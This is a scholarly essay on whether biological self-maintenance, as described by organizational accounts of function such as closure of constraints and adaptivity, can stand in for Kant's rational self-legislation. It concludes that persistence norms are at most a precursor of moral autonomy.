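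Kant did not foresee that Darwin would explain, through natural selection, how organs come to suit their tasks without anyone intending it. One might object that this makes Darwin the Newton of the blade of grass, but his explanation gives us less reason to attribute to the tree an idea of what it should be. Jones regards Kant's influence on modern theories of biological autonomy as highly problematic because it is hard to reconcile with Kant's own idealism.

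### Heautonomy

In the third *Critique*, Kant describes the power of judgement, not the organism, as giving itself a law. He distinguishes two ways of judging. In determining judgement, we already have a rule and apply it to a case, as a doctor does when she recognizes the symptoms of measles in a child. In reflecting judgement, we have only the case and must look for a rule, as a naturalist does when she finds a beetle that nobody has described.

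A naturalist can't deduce from the laws of physics that beetles fall into species and genera that people can understand. Nature might have been too varied for us to find any order in it. To look for order at all, she has to assume that nature is suited to our powers of understanding. Kant says that judgement prescribes this assumption as a law to itself, not to nature, to guide its reflection on nature, and he calls this "heautonomy" (5:185–186). The added "he-" comes from the Greek reflexive pronoun and stresses that the law applies only to the power that gives it.

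Vaccarino Bremner, in *Remarks on Kant's Post-Critical Conception of the Autonomy of Reason*, stresses that this law is normative rather than psychological, because it concerns how we ought to judge, not how people actually think. If the beetle fits no known genus, a naturalist who gives up looking for its place falls short of this law, but the beetle has not broken any law. *Kant and Teleology* also treats the principle of nature's purposiveness as one that judgement gives itself. This self-given law is separate from the self-organization of trees, which the same book discusses, because the botanist gives the law to herself.

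### The self-making subject

In his unfinished manuscript, now called the *Opus postumum*, Kant writes "I make myself" (22:82). Vaccarino Bremner explains that Kant came to say this while trying to connect the a priori foundations of natural science with physics, which studies particular forces. Human beings seemed to offer a connection, because each of us is both a living body subject to physical laws and a thinker who gives experience its form. When a woman pushes against a stuck door, for instance, she feels her own effort and the door's resistance, and understands both as events involving one body among others. Kant thinks that by connecting her perceptions in this way, she makes herself into an object of her own experience.

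He then extends the idea to morality. He writes that not even God can make a man morally good, because the man has to make himself good (21:83).

Kleingeld found that the principle of autonomy almost disappears from Kant's later moral philosophy. Vaccarino Bremner replies that it survives in a broader form in the *Opus postumum*, where Kant calls ideas "laws of thought which the subject prescribes to itself" and then adds the single word "Autonomy" (21:93). Vaccarino Bremner argues in *The Unity of Reason, Reconsidered* that this autonomy covers theoretical as well as practical ideas, and that it grew out of the heautonomy of reflecting judgement.

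If she is right, Kant came to think that there is more to autonomy than giving moral laws. But he extended the concept to other kinds of thinking, not to beings that don't think. The subject who makes herself in these passages is conscious of herself. This subject makes her experience of herself as an object and her character as a moral person, while a tree makes wood and leaves. Vaccarino Bremner also holds that a faculty can be autonomous only if it has the authority to prescribe, and Kant's description of the tree gives it no such authority. The manuscript is weak evidence in any case, since Kant did not always write in full sentences and the order of its pages is uncertain.

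### Deriving a self-organizing nature from autonomy

*Kant, Autonomy, and the Self-Organizing Cosmos*, a recent dissertation from the University of California, Riverside, argues in the opposite direction, from human autonomy to self-organization in nature. It relies on what Kant calls the highest good, a world in which people are virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be. We are morally required to pursue this good, and the dissertation argues that it is possible only if nature forms a purposive unity. We must therefore postulate on practical grounds that nature organizes itself, although theoretical reason can never establish that it does.

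According to the dissertation, when we judge something to be self-organizing, we treat it as if an idea within it guided it. We take it to have a coherent identity, to have parts and a whole that cause one another, and to interact selectively with its surroundings. We also assume that success reinforces its organization and that failure leads to its revision. The dissertation applies this schema to organisms, ecosystems, and even convection cells, the circulating currents that can form in a pan of oil heated from below. It also argues that we have a direct duty to preserve nature's self-organization, because people have bodies and we can't will their happiness without willing a natural world that organizes itself.

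The inference from a purposive nature to a self-organizing one is open to doubt. In the second *Critique*, Kant explained how the highest good is possible by postulating God as the author of nature, and a world arranged by God could suit moral beings without organizing itself. Convection cells also fit the schema poorly. Their currents stop when the heat is turned off, but this isn't bad for them in the way that wilting is bad for a plant. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows how autonomous beings must regard nature, not that an ecosystem gives itself a law.

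### Does having a law amount to giving one?

The best argument for counting the tiger as a lawgiver starts from a premise Reath shares with Kleingeld and Willaschek, that humans don't enact the Moral Law either. If a law can be our own because it belongs to our nature as rational beings, instinct can be the tiger's own because it belongs to her nature as a tiger. Nobody imposed it on her, and it sets a standard of success that she can fail to meet. A similar argument could apply to a tree, since it grows the parts in which its law operates.

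Someone who holds that the tiger governs herself can also answer the objection that Kant regards desires as alien to the will. A person's desires can be alien to her because she can step back from them and ask whether to act on them. The tiger can't do this, so there is nothing in her for her hunger to be alien to.

The best argument against self-government without reason is Kant's distinction between acting according to laws and acting according to the representation of laws. A falling stone wouldn't be giving itself the law of gravity even if that law came entirely from the stone's own nature. Korsgaard (2009) herself makes a similar distinction in *The Activity of Reason*. She says that to be rational, one has to follow a requirement as an instruction, as a cook follows a recipe, and not just have attitudes that happen to fit it. A cook who realizes she has skipped a step can go back to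 it, whereas her stomach digests the meal in a regular order without following instructions.

The tiger falls between the cook and the stomach. She corrects her movements by her instincts, changing course when the deer turns, but she has nothing by which to correct the instincts themselves. Hutton cites Clinton Tolley's argument that laws can serve as imperatives for a mind only if the mind can deviate from them. The tiger can miss the deer, but she can't disobey her instincts, because whenever she resists one she is following another. A holy will can't disobey its law either, but unlike the tiger, it represents what the law requires as good.

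The argument against the tiger's autonomy is stronger. The reply about alien desires shows that she isn't heteronomous in the way the lying borrower is, but it doesn't show that she is autonomous, because a being can be free of alien influences without having a law that it recognizes. Her principle also depends on how tigers happened to evolve. It would have been different if deer had been poisonous, and it gives no other kind of being a reason to hunt. If instinct were enough for autonomy, it would be hard to explain why a human who simply acts on her strongest desire isn't governing herself in the same sense.

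The tree has a weaker claim to self-government than the tiger, because it doesn't represent anything and because, on Kant's view, we can't say that it really has purposes. According to modern theories of self-maintenance, however, an organism's norms are real features of it. If these theories are right, the tree has a standard that doesn't depend on the botanist's judgment. They would still have to explain how such a standard could have authority over a being that can't recognize it.

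## Autonomy as the persistence of normative function

A tree has a standard of its own only if its parts are supposed to do certain things whether or not a botanist thinks so. Philosophers use the term "normative function" for a contribution that a part is supposed to make, because the part can succeed or fail at making it. A heart that stops beating has failed at something, unlike a stone that stops rolling. Philosophers disagree about what gives the heart its function.

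Some theorists start from the way living things keep themselves in existence. They don't form a school and they differ on important points, but they all consider a system autonomous because its activity sustains the organization that sets its norms. We can therefore call their proposals persistence accounts. It is safer to call the systems self-maintaining, since this leaves open whether they are autonomous in Kant's sense.

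### Functions and natural selection

On the rival view, which most philosophers of biology have favoured, a part's function is whatever its ancestors were selected for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals leave more offspring, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. A diseased heart is still supposed to pump, because natural selection favoured pumping in earlier hearts.

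If this is the whole explanation, the standard for how an animal's heart should work comes from the history of other animals. The animal's norms would then come from outside it, as a watch's do, so they would not be evidence that it governs itself.

Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), give several reasons for rejecting the selection-based account. One involves an exact copy of a living horse, assembled by chance. Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of the account, accepts that the copy's parts would have no functions, because the copy has no ancestors. But its heart would keep it alive just as the original's does. Christensen and Bickhard conclude that, on this account, having a function makes no causal difference to anything.

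The account also does not distinguish failures by how much they matter. Heart failure kills, while a short-sighted monkey may get by if it listens harder for predators and watches its companions. Yet the heart and the eyes count as equally dysfunctional, because both fail to do what selection favoured. Many parts also do more than one job. Calf muscles help blood circulate when they move, which is why passengers who hardly move their legs on long flights can develop blood clots. It is hard to say whether selection ever favoured calf muscles for this, but they help circulation either way.

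Christensen and Bickhard's most ambitious objection is that the account presupposes norms. Selection favours a new trait only if the trait is already useful, and whatever is useful is good in some way. A defender could answer that selection requires only that some animals leave more offspring than others, which we can establish by counting. This answer avoids the circularity, but then a new trait has no function in the first animal that has it, even if it repeatedly saves that animal's life.

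They don't dispute that selection explains how organisms came to have their parts, and they allow it some role in explaining what it is for a part to *have* a function. But they claim that the basic norms don't come from selection.

### From decay to a requirement

Christensen and Bickhard begin with the difference between a rock and a living cell. The rock got its structure when magma cooled, and it keeps that structure although the cooling ended long ago. A cell is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which differences in temperature and concentration have evened out. It can stay that way only by taking in energy, which it has to do work to get. If the work stops, the cell breaks down into its chemical constituents. Splitting a rock also produces two smaller rocks, whereas cutting a cell in half at an arbitrary point usually doesn't produce two cells.

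These processes depend on one another. Suppose a system consists of processes A, B and C. Each needs what the other two produce, and can run only while those two stay within certain limits and the surroundings are suitable. In an animal, the heart pumps nutrients to the cells, whose chemistry powers the heart and the other muscles. The muscles let the animal breathe and eat, which supplies the cells.

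Each process therefore has something it must do for the others to continue, and it soon stops without them. Christensen and Bickhard identify norms with the limits within which the parts must operate for the whole to survive, and they treat an unmet requirement as the basic kind of dysfunction. When a heart stops, the cells no longer get the nutrients they need. Whether the heart is failing to do what selection favoured is secondary. On this account, we can measure how serious a failure is by how many other processes depend on the one that failed. Calf muscles can also contribute to circulation without having evolved for it.

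Christensen and Bickhard argue that their account avoids the circularity of earlier theories of feedback, which explained goals by feedback and feedback by goals. They rely on two physical conditions, holding together as a whole and doing work, each of which can occur without the other. A rock holds together without doing work, and many processes do work that doesn't hold them together. A cell differs from both because the work it does holds it together.

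### Kant's organisms without the "as if"

Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela connected this way of thinking with Kant in a 2002 article. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana had earlier described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the components that carry out those processes, along with a boundary around them. Weber and Varela saw this as the kind of organism Kant describes in the third *Critique*, whose parts produce one another. But Kant had allowed purposes only as a guide for studying organisms, while Weber and Varela thought that organisms really have them.

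Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, describes a minimal chemical system of this kind. A substance A turns into B and a waste product. B turns into C and a membrane molecule, and C combines with food to make two molecules of A, which starts the cycle again. The membrane molecules assemble into a membrane around the system. B has to produce them fast enough to replace those that decay. The membrane must let food in slowly enough that the system doesn't burst, but fast enough to keep the cycle going.

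In a 2024 critical review, the philosopher Moss objects that later theorists in this tradition adopted Kant's description of organisms but not his caution about attributing purposes to them. Kant advised taking the purposive organization of a living thing as given, then explaining as much as possible mechanically. Moss doubts that anyone has justified going further. The objection has little force against the chemical description, which doesn't mention purposes, but it does apply to the further claim that B *ought* to achieve its rate of production.

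### Closure

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turned the idea into a definition. They hold that a trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It contributes to maintaining the organization of the system.
2. That organization exerts constraints under which the system produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system is organizationally differentiated, which means that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

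A heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping keeps the animal alive, the body grows and sustains the heart, and the same body produces lungs, kidneys and much else. Oxygen fails the second condition, because an animal needs oxygen but doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore say that oxygen is useful but has no function.

The first two conditions together form a loop, which Mossio and colleagues call closure. Because of this loop, we can explain why the heart is there by saying that it pumps blood, since without the pumping the animal would die and its heart with it. Defenders of the selection-based account give the same explanation, but they apply it to the hearts of ancestors. Mossio and colleagues can apply it to the animal's present heart, so the standard comes from the same organism that has to meet it.

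Later versions describe the loop more exactly. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, explains that a constraint affects a process without being altered by it while the process runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged. But enzymes eventually break down, and the cell needs other constraints, such as ribosomes, to make new ones. Closure exists when each constraint in a set depends on at least one other and helps to maintain at least one other.

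### Adaptivity

Closure by itself is all or nothing, because either the loop holds or the system falls apart. Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed in 2005 that early writers on autopoiesis often justified their claims with "otherwise it disintegrates". He objected that this doesn't explain how things can go better or worse for a system that is still alive. Closure doesn't distinguish a bacterium that is running out of sugar from a well-fed one as long as both still produce themselves.

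Di Paolo proposed that a living system also needs adaptivity, the capacity to respond to the direction in which its condition is changing. When an adaptive system approaches the limit of what it can survive, it changes its activity to move away from that limit. A hungry bacterium, for example, swims towards more sugar while it still can. Adaptivity therefore allows a system to succeed or fail through its own activity while it is still alive.

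### A toy model

The following example is an illustration and does not describe any real organism. Suppose a system has a level of integrity, x, which changes each hour according to

dx/dt = r − 0.1x

The system loses a tenth of its integrity x per hour, and repair restores an amount r. But the repair machinery is part of the system, and it runs only while x is at least 50.

If r is 8, x settles at 80, because at that level the system also loses 8 per hour. If r then drops to 4, integrity starts to fall towards 40, but it reaches 50 after about 14 hours and the repair machinery stops. The remaining integrity then halves roughly every seven hours. To stay at 50, the system must replace the 5 units it loses per hour, so repair is supposed to supply at least 5. That minimum follows from the rate of decay and the threshold, regardless of what an observer wants the system to do.

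Barandiaran distinguishes three conditions in a similar model of a cell and its food, and all three apply here. The system is viable while x is at least 50 and repair supplies 5 or more, because it can then continue indefinitely. It is precarious if x is above 50 but repair supplies less than 5, because it will collapse unless something changes. It is terminal if x is below 50, because nothing can restart the repairs.

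He also defines the norm for each precarious state as the slowest steady change that would still save the system. If x is 80 and r has dropped to 4, repair must increase by about 0.043 every hour, or by about 0.08 if x has already fallen to 60. An adaptive system would contain something that makes this correction in time.

The words "supposed to" still need a defence. The equation implies that the system will collapse if repair stays below 5, but not that repair ought to supply 5. Corti thinks defenders of persistence accounts infer what an organism's parts ought to do from what the organism needs in order to exist. He argues that this conclusion does not follow directly, and suggests that they might do better simply to stipulate that such needs are what they mean by biological norms.

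Corti is right about the inference, but the stipulation would not be arbitrary. Marcel Weber (not the Weber who wrote with Varela) analyses a function in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?* as a relation that includes a goal state, such as survival. John Searle had argued that functions exist only because we value life and survival. Perhaps we choose survival as the goal, but once we have chosen it, we can discover whether a given rate of repair serves it. The resulting norm holds relative to that goal, and whether it could have moral authority is a separate question.

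### Three things that may persist

When a system maintains itself, the system may persist, or its organization, or a norm, and these can come apart.

The system is the individual thing, such as a particular woman or bacterium, and it can persist while its organization changes. When a woman loses her sight, she has to find food and move around in other ways, and Mossio and colleagues would say she has shifted to a new regime of self-maintenance. Her eyes had a function in the old regime, but unlike her heart, they weren't indispensable to every regime open to her.

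The organization is the pattern in which processes depend on one another, and it can outlast the individual. When a cat dies, the way its heart, lungs and muscles depended on one another continues in its kittens. This matters for reproductive organs, which do little to keep an animal alive and which its offspring did not produce. Mossio and colleagues accept that these organs have no function in the individual animal, but suggest that they have one in a larger system of many generations, each producing the next. They admit that they have no worked-out theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) took up the problem two years later in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*.

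A norm can stay the same even when every part is replaced. Suppose each component of the toy model's repair machinery is gradually replaced with one made of a different material. As long as the system still loses a tenth of its integrity per hour and repair still stops below 50, the new machinery must supply at least 5, as the old did. But if the system starts to lose a fifth per hour, the requirement doubles to 10, even if the repair machinery keeps all its parts. Norms therefore depend more on the organization than on the particular parts, and an individual can survive a change in its norms.

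Artificial hearts are a real case of this. Christensen wrote in 2012 that the dysfunction caused by a failed heart goes away when another mechanism moves the blood. The body still needs circulation, and a machine now provides it. The patient's body does not produce the machine, however, so under Mossio and colleagues' second condition it is only useful, like oxygen, and has no function. To attribute a function to it, they would have to count surgeons and factories as part of the system.

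Moss sees a contradiction in the claim that living things can change their organization to survive. If the organization sets the norms, it is unclear what norm could require the system to replace that organization. Two defenders of closure, Virenque and Mossio, answer that the system preserves a "more fundamental (and less contingent) identity", but Moss thinks this answer only asserts that the problem has a solution.

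Their answer works for changes that an organism is already equipped to make. Some bacteria, for example, can switch to digesting lactose when glucose runs out. Both ways of feeding, and the switch between them, belong to one wider organization in which the switch has a function. The answer does not work for an entirely new organization that nothing in the old one prepared for, because no norm of the old organization required the change, even though the system may persist.

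### The candle flame

A candle flame also keeps itself going. It keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporizes wax, and causes air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste gases. The toy model fits the flame fairly well if x stands for heat, because the flame cools unless burning replaces the heat, and burning stops below a certain temperature. If having a requirement for continued existence were enough to have a norm, the flame would have one.

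Christensen and Bickhard respond to such simple cases by saying that cells contain equipment for converting energy into useful forms and responding flexibly to disturbances. Mossio and colleagues concede that the flame has closure and say that closure grounds norms, but they deny that the flame's parts have functions, because it isn't differentiated. All its chemical reactions contribute to a single pattern, whereas a cell produces a membrane, DNA and enzymes, each of which contributes differently.

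Yet Mossio and colleagues list several ways in which the flame sustains itself. They could reply that these are effects of one structure rather than several. But the rising current of air is a fairly distinct structure. The flame produces it, and it brings in oxygen without being used up. If we describe the flame in enough detail, we could perhaps find several such structures, so whether a system meets the third condition may depend on how finely we describe it.

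The philosopher Justin Garson has argued that the theory of closure of constraints applies to too many things. Rider, in *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model*, replies that critics like Garson have misunderstood the theory's purpose, because it is a model that deliberately leaves out detail so that it can apply widely. This is a reasonable defence of closure as a tool for biologists. It is less help to someone who wants closure to show that a system governs itself, since a flame would then count as self-governing if it met the criteria for closure.

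### Who draws the boundary?

Persistence accounts also have to settle what counts as one system. Christensen and Bickhard include species, which hold together through reproduction, and cities. Mossio and colleagues suggest that ecological networks may also qualify. They also say that a nose may have the secondary function of supporting glasses, and a heart that of making a noise doctors can use, because each effect helps to maintain a person within a larger social and technical system. They admit that whether a regime counts as basic or more complex depends on the context in which the class of systems is defined.

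If an observer chooses the boundary, the norms seem to depend on the observer too. A city may need a bus driver to work through a fever, while her body needs her to rest. Whether she is supposed to stay home depends on which system we consider. Corti points out that defining a constraint involves a similar choice of timescale, since an enzyme is unaltered only over a short enough period.

Defenders of persistence accounts can reply that people choose which system to study but don't invent the dependencies they find there. The driver's heart does need her lungs, and perhaps the city also needs its drivers. A cell's chemistry even produces the membrane that forms its boundary. Overlapping systems are then no great problem for biologists, who can study the driver and the city in turn, but they are a greater problem for a theory of self-government, which has to specify which norms are the driver's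 own.

### What counts as malfunction?

A theory of function must allow that a part can work badly while the organism is still alive. This is difficult if the system's survival is the only norm. Barandiaran points out that every part would then count as functioning until the organism died.

Saborido, Moreno and Mossio responded by adding a second order of norms, which come from regulation. When an animal senses danger, its nervous system prepares it to run and its heart beats faster. They would say a coronary artery malfunctions if it does what the resting body needs but can't widen enough for the extra blood, as regulation now requires.

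Barandiaran thinks their definition excludes too much. Under it, an artery that has become too narrow even at rest wouldn't be malfunctioning, and neither would a nervous system that failed to respond to danger, unless something else regulated it. He argues that one kind of norm is enough if performance can vary by degrees, and he distinguishes three ways a part can fall short. Suppose the toy system has a regulator, x is 80 and repair has just dropped to 4. If the regulator increases repair by 0.03 per hour, it acts in the right direction but too slowly, and the system reaches the threshold after about 17 hours instead of 14. Barandiaran calls this subfunction. If the regulator reduces repair by 0.1 per hour, it malfunctions, and the system reaches the threshold after only about ten and a half hours. If it does nothing when it should act, it is nonfunctional.

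It can still be unclear which part is at fault. If a cell is starving, its membrane may absorb food too slowly, or the cell may swim too slowly to find enough. Barandiaran proposes varying each process within its physically possible range to see which change would meet the requirement. If something is blocking the membrane's channels, the search continues until it reaches the missing enzyme that should have removed the blockage.

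Compensation makes the search harder. When one kidney fails, the other grows and filters more blood, so the body's requirement may be met for years. A defender of the selection-based account can immediately call the first kidney dysfunctional, but Barandiaran has to show that its failure harms the organism. He argues that the extra work gradually scars the healthy kidney, and that the rest of the body, including its blood vessels, is organized around two working kidneys. The scarring is good evidence of dysfunction, but the arrangement of the vessels is weaker evidence because an organism could be arranged for two organs and do equally well with one.

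Barandiaran also concedes that a norm does not itself cause anything. The fact that a heart is supposed to pump adds nothing to the effects of its actual pumping. This weakens Christensen and Bickhard's complaint that functions make no causal difference on the selection-based account, since norms make none on a persistence account either. Their remaining complaint is that an organism's norms should depend on facts about how it works now, so that the heart of the horse assembled by chance would have a function.

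## Whether persistence can replace legislation by reason

On a persistence account, even a horse assembled by chance has its own norms, whether or not it can recognize them. If such norms could replace legislation by reason, as Kant understands it, a being could be a law to itself just by keeping itself going.

Moss finds it ironic that theorists who trace their concept of autonomy back to Kant now apply it to systems that preserve themselves and use everything around them for that purpose, which Moss calls "looking out for number one". Kant never applied his own concept to organisms, because he thought an autonomous being must recognize that its maxims have to hold for every rational being and that it may not use others merely as means. The irony doesn't prove these theorists wrong, since people can extend a concept, but it is a reason to compare the two concepts point by point.

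### Five points of comparison

| | Kant's autonomy | Persistence accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the norm | Practical reason | The organization that keeps the system going |
| What counts as error | Acting on a maxim that the agent cannot will as a universal law | Falling short of what the system needs to continue |
| Relation to the self | The agent can recognize the law as a principle of her own reason | The system produces the parts to which the norm applies, and need not recognize it |
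| Universality | One law for every rational being | Different requirements for different organizations |
| Authority | Unconditional | Holds if the system is to continue |

The two concepts are most alike in where the norm comes from. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, contrast organisms with artefacts such as coffee machines. Whether a machine is broken depends on what its designer or user wants from it, so the same machine can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. An organism's norms depend on what it needs to keep existing. But Kant is stricter, since he treats even a person's own desires as an outside source.

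Kant's moral law and a persistence norm can both be violated. A man who lies every day is still fully subject to the law against lying, but a cell that falls far enough short of what it needs dies, and then nothing is required of it. Adaptivity allows for smaller failures from which the cell can recover, but a persistence norm still stops applying to anything that fails it completely.

A persistence theorist could claim universality too, by saying that every living thing is under the same norm, to maintain itself. Kant rejected a similar proposal about happiness. At 5:28 he mentions King Francis I, who supposedly said that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted, namely Milan. Their shared aim set the two kings against each other. Likewise, when there is only enough sugar for one of two bacteria, their shared need gives them no common law.

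### Do this or cease to exist

In the previous section's toy model, repair has to supply at least five units an hour if the system is to last. For Kant, a requirement that depends on an aim in this way is hypothetical. But a cell, unlike a person, can't escape the requirement by giving up the aim. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and Egbert quote, wrote that an organism's intrinsic goal is "to be". So one could reply that the norm is conditional only in form, because its condition holds as long as the organism exists.

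Kant had already considered happiness as an aim that nobody can give up. He says we can presuppose that all human beings want to be happy, by a necessity of their nature (4:415). He still classes advice about happiness as hypothetical because it recommends actions only as means, so a norm can be both inescapable and conditional.

Barandiaran and Egbert take another reply from Kant himself. David Hume had pointed out that statements about what is the case don't entail statements about what ought to be. They credit Kant with solving this problem by looking for norms in what makes a thing possible rather than in what it happens to be. In their example, linguistic communication would be impossible if everybody lied all the time, so truthfulness is a norm for speakers.

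The appeal to persistence doesn't close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". That a cell could not exist without repair is a fact about the cell, and it implies nothing about what ought to happen unless the cell ought to exist. The example of lying doesn't help either. Slavery could not survive if everybody helped captives to escape, but that doesn't create a duty to return them. A woman who helps a captive escape doesn't need slavery to continue for her plan to work. But Kant's borrower, who falsely promises to repay a loan, relies on the practice of promising, which his maxim would destroy if everybody acted on it. Kant doesn't need to assume that this practice ought to last.

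Persistence theorists could answer that Korsgaard's Kantian argument has the same form as theirs. She holds that someone who doesn't govern herself by principles is not an agent, which sounds like "do this or cease to be an agent". But a person can use reason to assess whether to go on living. A firefighter who decides that she has good reason to risk her life relies on some standard for what counts as a good reason, and, as Korsgaard's defenders told Enoch, she can't question all such standards at once. A norm of survival therefore can't replace the standard by which she assesses survival.

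The argument from authority succeeds for beings that deliberate. Applied to a cell, it shows only that the cell's norms aren't moral, which most persistence theorists would accept.

### Whose purpose is it?

The philosopher García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, doubts that persistence accounts have established even that organisms have purposes. He holds that an activity has a purpose only if it is for the good of someone or something, its beneficiary, and that a cycle alone doesn't provide one. In some chemical reactions, molecule A helps produce B, B helps produce C, and C helps produce more of A. The cycle sustains itself by producing new A molecules, but the original ones gain nothing. He doesn't think the "set" of molecules can be the beneficiary either, because it is only an abstraction.

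He finds the same gap in the theory of closure. He thinks its defenders assume, without showing, that the network of constraints works for the good of an individual. He also argues that self-organizing processes tend to use up energy and materials as fast as they can, which undermines the conditions that keep them going. His preferred theory, teleodynamics, requires several such processes to be linked so that each holds back the others' tendency to run down. The linked processes can then protect an individual from dissolving.

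A defender of closure could answer that the beneficiary is the system that continues. But this assumes that continuing is good for the system, which is what García-Valdecasas wants explained. He is right to ask for this explanation, because self-government requires a self. Even so, finding a beneficiary would not show that the system gives itself a law, since Kant's prudent merchant acts for his own benefit without acting autonomously.

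Persistence theorists also disagree with most others who draw on Kant's ideas about organisms. According to *Living is a teleologically-constituted mode of being* (2025), which follows a classification by Gambarotto and Nahas, most Kantian approaches to purpose in biology are heuristic, meaning they treat purposes only as an aid to research, as Kant did. Replacing reason with persistence therefore depends on the less common view that organisms really have purposes.

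### Tumours, tapeworms and secret police

A growing tumour releases signals that make nearby blood vessels grow into it, and the vessels bring the oxygen its cells need. If we treat the tumour as a self-maintaining system, the vessels have the function of feeding it, and a drug that closes them makes them fail at that function. A tapeworm is an easier case, since it is an organism and its hooks are supposed to hold it in its host's gut.

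Persistence accounts that cover social systems have a worse problem. In a police state, informers name dissidents, police arrest the dissidents, the arrests frighten people into paying their taxes, and the taxes pay the informers. On such an account, an informer who can't bring himself to report his neighbour is a part that isn't working properly.

Persistence theorists can accept all this without approving of it. They can say that the vessels are functional for the tumour and harmful to the patient, and that a doctor needs to know both. That is a good answer in biology. But we side with the patient, and we need a further standard to justify that, because the tumour and the patient both need certain things to persist.

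Bad systems don't always destroy what they live on, so they don't always fail by their own standard. Many tumours kill the patient, but some tapeworms live in their hosts for years, and slave-owning societies have lasted for centuries. It would be strange if slavery were wrong only because it was unstable. García-Valdecasas's requirement of a beneficiary may exclude the police state, which is not an individual, but it doesn't exclude the tapeworm.

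Moss proposes looking for the origins of norms in cooperation instead of self-preservation. He cites experiments from 2023 in which bacteria responded to changes in their environment by forming clusters of many cells. He also mentions "Outonomy", a Spanish research project led by Leonardo Bich and Xabier Barandiaran, which set out to extend theories of biological autonomy beyond the individual. These proposals answer the objection that persistence norms are selfish, but they don't solve the problem of wrong norms, because people can also cooperate in doing wrong, as informers and secret policemen do.

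A debate about personal autonomy helps explain what the police state lacks. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected that Frankfurt's test, whether people want to have the desires that move them, only distinguishes one kind of inner harmony from another. For example, someone may want to have her desire to be a missionary only because her religious community has pressed her to. They proposed replacing autonomy with "orthonomy", or right rule, in which a person's desires and deliberation respond to reasons. In *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, O'Shea argues that responding to reasons is part of governing oneself, since self-rule without it is arbitrary. The objection to Frankfurt also applies to closure, because closure is a kind of harmony among the parts of a system.

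Critics say that views like O'Shea's take the self out of self-government. If reasons do the governing, the person seems like a boy whose father "helps" him walk so much that the boy isn't really walking. O'Shea replies that the ability to recognize reasons belongs to the person, even if their authority doesn't come from her. Kant would want that authority to lie in her own reason as well.

O'Shea grants that inner harmony matters. Following the poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller, he says that a person whose reason merely suppresses her feelings governs herself only in a limited way. Persistence theorists are therefore right to care about how well the parts of a self work together, but this harmony is not enough to give the self's norms any authority.

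### Dying rather than lying

In one of Kant's examples, a ruler threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence. The man ought to refuse, even though he will die. If his most basic norm were to continue existing, that norm would seem to require him to lie.

A persistence theorist could say that biological norms apply to hearts and lungs, not to what a man says in court. This would remove the conflict, but it would also leave the man without guidance on what to do, which a replacement for the Moral Law has to provide.

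Another option is to base the norm on the persistence of something larger than the individual. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but the sting protects the colony, and parents sometimes die to save their children. But the accused man may be a stranger whose death would make no difference to the witness's family or community. The ruler may even be right that convicting him would make the state more secure, in which case the norm of the larger system requires the witness to lie.

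A theorist could also choose a different kind of self. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* connects an agent's goals to maintaining its sensorimotor organization and identity, which consist in its ways of perceiving and acting. One could extend this to moral character and say that the man dies in order to remain honest. But his character ends when he dies on the gallows, so his death doesn't preserve it. If he lied, he might regret it and then be honest for another thirty years. A man who wanted as much honesty as possible in his life might therefore choose to lie. The man who refuses is following a principle against acting dishonestly now, rather than trying to prolong his honesty.

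Kant treats staying alive as one of the duties that fall under the Moral Law. At 4:422 he argues against suicide motivated by self-love on the ground that self-love has the function of furthering life. This somewhat resembles a persistence theory, but Kant uses the function to test whether a maxim could be a law of nature, and the test's authority doesn't come from the function. Nor does he think that preserving one's life settles every question. At 6:423 he leaves open whether Curtius, a legendary Roman who threw himself to certain death to save his country, committed self-murder.

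### Rejecting a norm that works

Suppose a woman has always deferred to her husband. The household runs smoothly, and nobody in it is ill or poor. She comes to think the arrangement is unjust and stops deferring, although she expects her life to become harder. She rejects the norm even though it helped keep the household going.

A self-maintaining system can also change what it does. For Barandiaran and Rama, genuinely goal-directed behaviour can end when the system coherently abandons its goal. For example, a man running for a train stops when he sees that it has left. But in their theory, goals belong to a web of means and ends connected to the system's self-maintenance. This explains why the man stops running better than why the woman stops deferring, because her reason is not that deference fails to maintain anything.

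Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. Moss reports that Virenque and Mossio, who trace cognition to how organisms make sense of their surroundings, see a problem in their own view. An organism makes sense of things in its own interest, but we expect knowledge to be true whatever our interests are. An astronomer may want to find out whether her theory is false even if that would ruin her career, and it is unclear how looking after oneself could develop into this attitude.

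Persistence theorists could answer that reasoners can't revise everything either. Kant doesn't think the woman could reject the Moral Law as she rejected deference, so his account also includes a norm that reasoners can't revise. This reply is fair. It shows that autonomy can't consist in being able to revise every norm one has, and the case of a perfect will, which would have nothing to revise, supports the same conclusion.

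Still, the woman uses her fixed point to judge the household, and she can give it as her reason for changing. An organism's need to survive affects what it does, but the organism doesn't judge anything by that need. The argument from revision therefore separates two ways a norm can be a system's own. The norm can arise from the system's organization, or the system can accept it for a reason. Persistence shows only the first, while Kant's autonomy also requires that the being can recognize the norm's authority.

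### Claiming only a precursor

Persistence theorists can avoid most of these arguments by claiming less. Barandiaran and Egbert say that simple behaviour, such as a bacterium swimming towards sugar, already has some of the most important properties of human action and is easier to model. They don't commit to the view that human agency is just a more complex form of biological agency. On this weaker view, a persistence norm would be a precursor of moral autonomy.

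This repair keeps two features of Kant's autonomy: the norm is not imposed from outside, and error is possible. It does not claim that the norm is universal or unconditionally authoritative, and it does not reintroduce reason, since reason can appear later as a new capacity.

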